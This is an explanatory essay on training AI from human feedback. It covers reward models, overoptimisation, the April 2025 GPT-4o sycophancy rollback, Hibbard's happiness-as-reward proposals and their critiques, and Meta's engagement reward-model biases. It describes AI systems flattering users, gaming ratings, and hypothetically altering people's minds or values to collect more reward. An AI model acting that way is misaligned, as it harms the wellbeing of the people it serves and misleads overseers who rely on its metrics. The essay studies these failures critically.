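# Learning human values from self-interested feedback and crediting actions for long-term wellbeing

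## Reward, wellbeing and credit over time: the basic ideas

Many AI systems learn from people's feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a purchase, a choice between two answers or a return visit the next day. Engineers turn this feedback into a reward signal, a number or judgement that rates the system's latest behaviour, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. People give feedback for their own reasons, usually within seconds. Their wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go over time (understood as feeling, satisfaction with life or flourishing), takes months or years to show. Anyone who wants such a system to benefit people must therefore work out what they value from feedback they gave for other purposes, and how the system's replies affect their lives long afterwards.

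Suppose a tired woman has been talking to a chat assistant for an hour. At midnight, she asks it whether she should go to bed or keep chatting. It replies warmly that the conversation has been lovely and there is no hurry to end it. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and stays until two. She does much the same on the following nights and sleeps badly for weeks, while the company's records show a satisfied user.

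Several things could have gone wrong here, and fixing one may not fix the others. One problem is how much anyone can infer about her values, the things she cares about, from the thumbs-up. It is decent evidence that she liked the reply, but she may also care about her sleep and about being patient with her children at breakfast. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a short textbook, Lambert (2025) traces the practice of training on human judgements to a meeting of economics, philosophy and optimal control. Lambert reports that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences over their own preferences. The woman at midnight wants to go on talking but would rather not want to, and a single thumbs-up cannot express both preferences.

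Somebody also has to notice the woman's bad sleep, record it, and work out how much of it the midnight reply caused. This is hard because three weeks of bad sleep can have many causes, including coffee, a deadline, a sick child and hundreds of other replies from the same assistant. Deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result is called temporal credit assignment. Even a designer who knew the woman's values perfectly, and so was certain that she cares about sleep, might not know which reply disrupted it.

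It is also unclear what goal the system learns, where "goal" means whatever the trained system reliably steers towards. Training on her thumbs-up might produce an assistant that aims to comfort people, to have long conversations, or to get thumbs-ups. All of these aims lead to the same warm reply on the night in question, so her rating doesn't show which one the assistant has learned. They would lead to different replies on a night when the comforting thing to do is to say goodnight.

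Feedback like hers is self-interested in the narrow sense that it serves the person who gives it. She taps because the reply pleased her, because she wants more like it, or because she wants the rating box to go away. This implies nothing about her character. A nurse who praises an assistant for helping her calm a frightened patient also gives a self-interested signal, because her praise reflects what suited her work that evening, even though that work was looking after someone else. The signal reflects the interests of other people, and of the giver's own later self, only as far as the giver has them in mind when she taps.

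### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. At each step, the system is in some situation, called a state. It selects an action using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in that state. The action brings a reward and a new state, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For the chat assistant, the state might be the conversation so far, the action its next reply, and the reward 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for silence.

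The aim is to collect a large total over time, and a large next reward may be a poor way to get one. The total has a name, the return, and the usual definition is a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as near ones, but when steps are short, a reward weeks away can count for almost nothing even if γ is very close to 1.

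A learner partway through a task does not know its return, because most of the rewards have yet to arrive, but it can keep an estimate. The state value V(s) is the return the learner can expect from state s onwards under its current policy. A state that gives no immediate reward may still have a high state value because good rewards usually follow it, and a state that is immediately rewarding may have a low one. Lambert points out that papers in this area use the word "value" both for this estimate and for a moral principle, without always marking which they mean. The two can differ greatly. If the reward is minutes of use, a state in which a user cannot put her phone down may have a very high state value even if she does not value it at all.

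How does the estimate improve? After each step the learner compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect, and the gap is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The old estimate is V(s). The new one is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the new state, s′. If the error δ is positive, the outcome was better than estimated, and V(s) goes up by a fraction of δ set by the step size α. If δ is negative, V(s) goes down. Many algorithms also use δ to adjust the policy, making an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

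The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. On leaving the office he expects 30 minutes. Five minutes later he reaches his car, sees rain, and expects another 35. In this example the "rewards" are minutes elapsed and nothing is discounted, so the prediction error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. With a step size of one half, his estimate for the moment of leaving the office rises from 30 to 35. He can make this correction as soon as he reaches the car, whereas a method that waits for the final outcome could not correct anything until he got home, 43 minutes after leaving the office. Prediction errors are therefore useful when outcomes come late. Information passes back one step at a time, from each state to the state before it, so over many repetitions a late result can alter the estimate for a much earlier moment.

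Now put numbers on the midnight conversation. Let the state value at midnight be 2, the thumbs-up be worth 1, γ be 0.9 and the step size 0.1. Suppose the company has collected reports of sleep on earlier occasions and has counted them as rewards, so that the system already gives a state value of −2 to "user still awake at two". Then the prediction error is

δ = 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 2 = −2.8

and the midnight estimate falls from 2 to 1.72, even though the user has just rated the reply as highly as she could. Suppose instead that nobody ever asked about sleep and that the only later rewards are further thumbs-ups, which give "user still awake at two" a state value of 2. The error is then 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8, and the estimate rises to 2.08. The woman, the reply and the lost sleep are the same in both versions. Credit assignment passes back whatever later rewards exist, and it has no way to supply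 one that nobody collected.

### Reward models, RLHF and proxies

So far we have taken the reward as given, which is harmless in chess. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a designer can specify a chess player's aims exactly, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Nobody can write down such a reward for a good reply at midnight. Lambert makes the same point with poetry. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which is better. Unlike a question about who is president, this one has no right answer.

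Engineers address the difficulty by training a reward model on human feedback to predict how much people would reward a given behaviour. Commonly, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the model gives higher scores to the sort of answer that people pick. The formula that turns picks into scores rests on an assumption about how people choose, which has problems of its own. The trained model can score any answer, including answers no person has read, at far lower cost than asking a person. However, Lambert describes the scores as, at best, a compression of many dimensions of preference into one number. He adds that preferences can shift while a labeller works through a long run of examples, and that the visual layout of the choices affects them too.

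Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model. Engineers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then train the system by reinforcement learning with the model's score as the reward. In the standard set-up for language models, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the starting state is a prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the episode ends after that answer receives a single score. No new state follows, so there is no discounting, and the term γV(s′) drops out of the prediction error at the level of whole replies. A standard RLHF run on the midnight conversation would score the warm reply and stop. The woman's sleep could influence the result only if the people whose judgements trained the reward model considered sleep when they judged.

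The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want. A proxy can work well until it is optimised heavily. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen then: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model mistakenly scores some answers too high, so a policy that searches hard for high scores will find both answers that people really like and answers that the model overrates. As the search continues, real improvements become scarcer and overrated answers make up more of the gains. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, in which the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse, although the proxy may still be rising.

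Human judgements are expensive, which makes it hard to measure this effect carefully with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used a fixed reward model, the "gold standard", in place of humans. Its labels trained a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers then optimised against the proxy and measured how the gold score changed. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a system produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a different curve for each method, but in both cases the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which gives some hope of predicting the damage. However, the gold standard was itself a model of approval, so the experiments did not examine the further gap between a person's approval and her wellbeing.

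That further gap appeared in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, on 25 April and rolled it back on 28 April because it had begun to validate nearly anything users told it. This fault is usually called sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that pleases the user without being justified. According to Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later, fuller account, it disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company judged that its changes had together weakened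 the influence of its primary reward signal.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data, and it called its own diagnosis an early assessment. But the episode shows that ratings given in the moment have been used to train a mass-market assistant, and that a company can monitor its measurements and still miss a problem until the public encounters it. OpenAI's promised remedy was to look at long-term satisfaction, which is closer to wellbeing than an immediate rating but is still a report of being pleased.

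### Behaviourism and the vocabulary of reward

Behaviourism, the school of psychology that John B. Watson launched in 1913 and B. F. Skinner took furthest, explained behaviour by an organism's history of reinforcement, without appealing to inner states. People often take reinforcement learning for its heir because the words "reward" and "reinforcement" come from the same studies of animal learning, and because a system whose policy shifts towards whatever has been rewarded looks much like one of Skinner's rats.

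The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes a hungry rat in an experimental chamber. If the rat presses a lever while a light is on and food follows, it becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. The midnight case has the same outline, but the machine is the learner, its warm reply takes the place of the lever press, and the person's thumbs-up takes the place of the food. Whether this commits anyone to a behaviourist picture of the person is disputed.

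In its fullest form, behaviourism held that psychology is the science of behaviour, not of inner processes, that the sources of behaviour lie in the environment, and that psychologists should either drop mental terms or translate them into behavioural ones. According to Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, radical behaviourists also assumed that no innate principles guide learning and that all learning happens through one general-purpose process. The cognitive revolution of the 1960s brought inner processes back into psychology and "styled itself a revolt against behaviorism" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Behaviorism*). Many of the older ideas about learning survived, and Gallistel found them still influential in connectionism, the study of learning in artificial neural networks.

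## The 2001 proposal to make human happiness a machine's reward

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed training a machine by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward in place of the food given to a rat. He revised the plan until 2008. It is an early and unusually complete attempt to build a system that serves people's long-term wellbeing. A critic on a mailing list called it behaviourist in 2002, but it depends on an inner simulation of the world, which Hibbard thought early behaviourist theories lacked. He gave up the plan in 2012 for a different reason from the one his best-known critic had raised.

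### Happiness as an innate reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed first training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into a far more intelligent machine as its innate reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The machine wouldn't have to learn that human unhappiness is bad, just as an animal doesn't have to learn that pain is bad. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions would count as rewards too, which together would give it a motive Hibbard called unconditional love.

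In present-day terms the recogniser is a reward model, though it uses how people look and sound rather than their choices between two answers. For the woman at midnight, her voice at breakfast would count along with her thumbs-up, if the machine were there to hear it. Hibbard assumed it would be, because he expected machine intelligence to develop in the servers behind everyday objects and to stay in constant contact with everyone.

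Hearing a bad mood at breakfast doesn't reveal its cause. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* proposes using simulation to find it. Neuroscientists had found a mechanism in animal brains that assigns credit when the delay between a stimulus and a reward is short and predictable. Real delays are often neither, but a machine with a world model can simulate the warm reply, the talk until two and the breakfast within a moment. This brings the reply and the bad mood close enough together for the same mechanism to connect them. Hibbard also suggested that consciousness is a simulator of this kind. The method depends heavily on the quality of the simulation. If the model has never learned that late nights lead to bad moods at breakfast, simulating the conversation won't reveal the connection, however many times the machine repeats it.

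The machine also needs a discount factor. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, wanted one that strongly favours the long term, so that the machine would not pander to immediate pleasure. By then he had also changed what the machine should look for to people's own expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He preferred these to any expert formula for wellbeing because they left people free to judge their own lives.

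Hibbard argued against controlling the machine with rules, using as his example Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Any such law is ambiguous, so somebody has to interpret it. If the machine does, the laws offer no protection, and if people do, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them. He worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". This is a good worry, but it also applies to his own plan, because the meaning of "happy" is at least as unclear as that of "injure".

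He also insisted that the machine should have no interests of its own. Natural selection had made people selfish, and he saw no need for engineers to repeat this. But he expected a machine that served people to acquire some derived interests, such as an interest in more accurate predictions, and at first he thought these would be safe because they were subordinate to human interests. He later saw that a machine might take resources from people to predict their happiness better. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) therefore allowed the machine more computing power only when its simulations showed a net gain in the happiness of others. A weakness of this rule is that it relies on the machine's own model to check for that gain.

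In the 2001 column, Hibbard thought it dangerous to reward a machine for being with people, since some people want to be alone. He suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract their company without forcing itself on them. That suggestion looks different now, because the midnight assistant keeps the woman up until two without forcing itself on her, by making the conversation pleasant enough that she stays.

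The last part of the plan was how to combine the happiness of many people. Hibbard warned against a simple average, which might reward a machine for letting unhappy people die. Suppose three people score 2, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 6, but if the first person dies and is no longer counted, it rises to 8. Hibbard took as his model a mother who values each child separately and puts her effort where it is most needed. In 2005 he proposed that the dead still be counted, at the most unhappy value, which in the example lowers the average to 5.3. He also proposed that the machine try to help the least happy first, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He noticed that the machine could then spend all its effort on one inconsolable person, and his 2008 version required only that unhappiness count for more than happiness.

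### Tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He suggested that a recogniser trained on smiling people might also give a high score to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A powerful enough machine could then collect far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces than by making people happy.

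In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicted itself because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

The two men argued about this on a public mailing list that June, in a thread called *Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky agreed that a very intelligent machine could tell human smiles from molecular faces, as any program can when two pictures have different pixels, but he worried that it might still put them in the same category. *Magical Categories*, a later essay (Yudkowsky, 2008), counted the ways a machine could sort images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and 2 to the power N ways of sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile". Each labelled photograph halves the number of sortings that still fit. After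 a million photographs, 2 to the power (N − 1,000,000) remain, and in a great many of them the molecular faces count as smiles. The machine has only the labels, and they aren't enough to identify the sorting that the people who labelled the photographs had in mind.

The count alone doesn't show that a machine will misclassify new examples. Every image classifier faces the same problem, and many classify new photographs well because learning algorithms favour some sortings over others. The difficulty is with objects unlike any in the training set. A weak machine can't make molecular faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile", and Yudkowsky argued that by the time the machine can make them, it is too late to correct it.

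Hibbard's reply also confused what a machine knows with what it is rewarded for. The machine's world model might include everything people mean by "happy", but if its reward comes from a recogniser that engineers fixed years earlier, that knowledge helps it find whatever the recogniser overrates. The objection to the 2001 design therefore succeeds, at least as a warning that nobody could rule out such a failure. Overoptimisation experiments in 2022 found a related but milder failure.

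But Hibbard had already changed the design. In his first message to the list, he quoted a 2004 paper in which recognition never stops learning. One set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. Another set learns how to behave, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognises. Two days later Hibbard rejected hard-wired recognition outright and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, with accurate and continually updated recognition, a model of what makes each person happy in the long run, and the safeguards about death and unhappiness. On 15 June Hibbard wrote that people agree very widely that a smiley face is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do.

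This is a better answer, since it applies the machine's intelligence to the category itself. Yudkowsky thought it only moved the gap. If agreement is the reward, the machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The revised design is particularly vulnerable to this because it is circular, counting only the agreement of those the machine currently recognises as human.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky added a case in which the machine goes wrong even though its concept of a smile is flawless. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and it seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it fixes people's faces in a permanent smile. The signal is still accurate, because these are real human smiles, but the machine has taken control of what produces them.

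Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised the same objection to the stronger version, arguing that a machine that knew where the brain's pleasure centres were could leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise such a person as satisfied with life. He said that satisfied people are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and hold curious conversations, and that the machine would share this understanding. His answer addresses permanent ecstasy, but not a machine that alters people so that they stay active, loving and busy and are content with much less.

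### The 2012 retraction

Six years later Hibbard conceded this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. The 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions of his proposal all contained this error. He did not concede the point about smiling faces, which he now called moot. In April of that year, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he had found Muehlhauser too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values. In September he withdrew only his claim about how a machine would act once it had learned to recognise satisfaction.

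He presented the error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and cited Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) and Daniel Dewey's paper "Learning What to Value" (2011). Hutter had defined an idealised agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The agent receives its reward as part of its observations. Hutter's definition does not distinguish a reward that people gave because their lives went well from one that the agent got by manipulating them.

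Dewey drew the consequence for design. According to *Value learning*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, he argued that even if engineers force rewards to track human values, an agent can alter its surroundings to make the rewards easier to obtain. If the reward is human happiness, it could alter the human mind. His alternative was an agent that does not know which utility function (a rule that scores whole courses of events) is the right one. As *Value learning* explains, it weighs all the candidates by their probability. For a possible history h, which includes the agent's own actions, the score is

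Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

with the sum running over every candidate function U. A thumbs-up is then evidence about which U is correct, and the agent no longer collects it for its own sake. Because h records how the thumbs-up came about, a sensible P would learn little from one that the agent had coaxed out of a tired user.

The design now depends on P, the rule that turns events into beliefs about values, which the designers have to supply. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the same forum, points out that this rule determines which actions and observations may change the agent's utility function. The post concludes that such an agent can't "wirehead" in the usual sense of seizing its own reward. But if the rule treats whatever people want at the end of history h as the correct values, the agent can change the correct U by changing what people want, which brings back the earlier problem.

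A perfect recogniser would remove the problem of the smiling faces but not Hibbard's error, since people whom the machine had altered really would be satisfied. Looking further ahead makes the error worse. Suppose that altering people loses the machine 2 units of reward today, because the process distresses them, and then brings in 0.1 extra at every later step. With discount factor γ, the later gains are worth 0.1γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.9, less than the 2 units lost, so the machine leaves people alone. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 9.9, so it alters them. Hibbard had asked for a high γ to stop the machine from pandering, but a high γ also increases the machine's incentive to change people.

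A weaker machine would have fewer ways to change what people want, but it could still do so through talk and selective attention, without brain surgery. Researchers have since studied ordinary recommender systems that shift their users' preferences.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the 2012 paper that replaced the old plan, divided the work between two agents. The first only learns. From a record h₀ of people's conversations and surroundings, it looks for the program q that maximises

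P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q)

The first factor is the probability that q would produce the record, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that shrinks as q gets longer. The selected program is a world model that contains a model of each person, including their values. Hibbard proves that this agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else, because the record is complete before the calculation starts and no report can change it. The proof doesn't cover collecting the record, which has to include conversations with people. Hibbard assigns these conversations to "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", which presupposes that somebody can already build safe agents of human ability.

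The second agent acts in the world. It scores a possible future by having its model of a person as she is now explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant could either help the woman get to bed on time or slowly turn her into someone who doesn't care about sleep or about her temper at breakfast. Today she would rate the first life 0.7 and the second 0.2, but afterwards she would rate them 0.7 and 0.95. An agent that maximises her later satisfaction would therefore change her, while one that uses her present values would help her get to bed on time.

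The agent combines the ratings of everyone on a list D₀, which its designers draw up before they switch it on:

u(F) = (1/|D₀|) × Σ f(r_d(F))

Here F is a possible future and r_d(F) is the rating that person d, as she is now, gives it. Because the list of people is fixed, there is no reason to create new people who are easy to please. The function f is steeper at low ratings than at high ones, so helping dissatisfied people counts for more. The paper leaves its exact form open. If f(r) = (3r − r²)/2, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. The discount factor stays close to 1, but giving the distant future this much weight no longer creates a reason to change people, because the ratings come from people as they are now.

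Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared the design with Stuart Russell's book on machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and acknowledged remaining difficulties, some of them practical. A computer could carry out the calculation in principle but not in practice. He called the function f "a hack", and he had no good theory for comparing one person's 0.6 with another's beyond confining everyone to the same scale.

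People's values change, for good reasons as well as bad, so a machine that kept applying the values it first learned would serve them badly. Hibbard therefore had the agent relearn everyone's values periodically. But an agent that judges the future by people's current values, and foresees that it will later act on different ones, has a reason to stop people from changing their minds. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent have a motive to influence the values they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

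Hibbard left open how people today would value futures in which their values are different. The woman at midnight might be glad to become someone who likes going to bed early, but appalled to become someone who no longer minds snapping at her children. The 2012 design relies on a model of her to distinguish these changes after a brief exploration of a simulated world.

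## Choosing what to measure: ratings, behaviour and reports of wellbeing

Hibbard tried measuring wellbeing by happy faces, then by statements of life satisfaction, then by ratings of simulated futures. A machine that did well on one of these measures could do badly on another. Anyone building such a system has to decide what wellbeing is and then find a signal that tracks it. A company that skips this decision will probably measure whatever its product already records, such as taps, minutes of use and sales.

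### What wellbeing could mean

On the simplest view, wellbeing is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Psychologists measure it by asking people at random times of day how they feel right then. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement about their life as a whole. Researchers often measure it by asking people where they stand on a ladder, with their worst possible life at step 0 and their best at step 10. Flourishing is broader and includes health, close relationships, a sense of purpose and good character, all of which a person can have while in a bad mood. Questionnaires on flourishing measure each of these separately.

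The woman who chatted until two would score differently on each measure. She would report feeling cheerful if prompted at half past midnight, but not at breakfast. A month later she might still put her life at step 7, because she likes her job and has not connected her tiredness with the assistant. A flourishing questionnaire would be more likely to pick up the bad sleep and the short temper. More data won't settle which measure is right, because that depends partly on what makes a life good.

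The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced happiness, the sum of a person's feelings as they occur, from remembered happiness, her judgment afterwards. In an experiment published in 1993, he and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more discomfort. People's memories of an experience seem to depend heavily on its worst moment and its ending, and very little on its duration. A system that learns from ratings collected at the end of an experience can therefore raise them by improving only the ending.

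### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as the prediction error δ, which reinforcement learning uses to correct its estimates. This error is the reward plus the discounted new value estimate, minus the old one. The value V is the agent's own estimate of its prospects, which may be wrong. They were writing about artificial agents and set aside whether such agents feel anything. In their scheme, pleasure corresponds to the reward r, and happiness is how much better things turned out than the agent expected. Their example is Mary, an air passenger who gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but her estimate of the future falls sharply, so δ is negative. If she had boarded expecting a crash, the announcement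 would have changed her estimate very little, and the drink would have left her happy on balance.

There is some evidence that people work this way. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose repeatedly between a sure reward and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were at that moment. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained their answers, but current earnings did not. The result held in a replication with 18,420 participants. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed prediction errors about probability, which players needed in order to learn the task, but not errors about size.

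Daswani and Leike tested their own formula on the 2014 data. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for the model that Rutledge and colleagues had fitted to human data and 0.59 for one that added up recent rewards. Daswani and Leike called the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in each round was close to zero, so a good result and a surprisingly good result were almost the same.

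Even if the formula is right about people, it would be a bad target. If a woman receives 1 unit of reward every day and her discount factor is 0.9, the correct estimate of her prospects, V, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With that estimate, her happiness each day is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If something keeps her estimate at 5, her happiness each day is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. Her days are the same, but she now counts as happy on every one of them. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. They also point out that an agent whose estimate stays low enough is happy at every step, though it would not act sensibly. A system that maximised people's prediction errors would do better to keep their hopes down than to improve their lives, because they would get used to each improvement.

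Lowering someone's hopes makes her unhappy at first. On the day her estimate falls from 10 to 5, her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −4.5, and at 0.5 a day afterwards she needs nine days to make up the loss. A system that gives enough weight to later gains would still lower her hopes, just as Hibbard's 2001 design would have altered people despite the distress this caused them.

### Six signals compared

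Designers in practice choose among signals like these, none of which measures wellbeing directly.

| Signal | What it reveals | Whose interest it reflects | Delay | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A reply pleased or annoyed someone enough to make them tap | The user's, at that moment | Seconds | Most people never tap; agreeable replies do well |
| Paid raters' comparisons | Which of two replies a rater judged better under written guidelines | The company's, through the guidelines; the rater's, through pay | Minutes to weeks | Haste, fatigue, guessing what the employer wants |
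| Continued use | The user stayed or came back | The user's impulse and the platform's revenue | Minutes to weeks | Habit and compulsion look like satisfaction |
| Purchases | Someone wanted a thing enough to pay for it | The buyer's and the seller's | Minutes to days | Richer people count for more; regret comes later |
| Physiological readings | Arousal, stress or brain activity | Nobody's by intention | Seconds | Fear and delight can look alike |
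| Surveys | How people describe their feelings, preferences or lives | The respondent's, on reflection | Minutes to years | Fatigue, passing mood, who agrees to answer |

The column on interests is easy to overlook. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) points out that social media platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising. They therefore need users to spend time on the platform and see ads. A minute of use can reflect the user's enjoyment, the advertiser's budget, or both, and the log records it the same way in each case.

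Paid raters have incentives too. Someone paid per comparison earns more by judging quickly, and someone worried about having work rejected has a reason to guess the expected answer. Raters also don't live with the results of their choices, such as the sleep a user might lose when a warm reply at midnight keeps them chatting.

Physiological readings avoid most of these motives, since few people can deliberately control their pulse. In gambling tasks, activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, predicted how happy people said they were, according to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*. But researchers needed people's own ratings to interpret the brain activity, and brain scans are unavailable for almost all conversations with chat assistants.

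### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had recently added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

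The account gives no weights, but made-up numbers show how a new signal can change which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With the same scores but the weight split evenly, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

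OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the model based on the favourable test results and later called this the wrong decision.

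The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them, so the test missed the same problems as the training. The testers' vague unease came from a different source and proved to be better evidence.

By the Sunday after the release, it was clear that the model was flattering people, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, before starting the full rollback. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An agreeable answer can do the most harm in those conversations,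 and the harm may take longest to appear.

### Meta's test of thumbs and continued use

Engineers at Meta have since described in more detail why such signals go wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and depth (how much active users engaged). In seven-day A/B tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions improved on the one before, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

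Nobody can compute a week's engagement from a single reply, so the team trained reward models as substitutes. The main one learned from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Others predicted what users would do. One estimated the probability of a thumbs-up and another the probability that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the warm reply at midnight would score well on both.

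In a small study, these two predictions agreed closely with the annotators' model. The team still concluded that reinforcement learning should not optimise them directly, and named four biases that a system could exploit.

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. The question made the answer possible but received no credit, so the model of thumbs-ups favoured wordy answers over questions. This is a failure of credit assignment inside a single conversation.
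- **Ending bias.** Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The model learned to associate approval with flattery, which the team compared to the trouble with ChatGPT.
- **Inconsistent ratios of positive to negative ratings.** Romantic role-play and image generation, for instance, drew different mixtures of approval and disapproval. A model can predict ratings quite well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply at all.
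- **Confounding context.** The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation. A contented user made almost any reply look good.

The team kept both predictions but limited their use to a procedure called rejection sampling. An existing model writes several replies to a real prompt, the reward models score them, and the best reply joins the training set if its score clears a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the kept replies. Predicted thumbs-ups and continuation help to rank the candidates, while the annotators' model guides the reinforcement learning. This limits the damage because rejection sampling only chooses among a handful of replies that a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the chat model towards replies that a predictor scores too highly.

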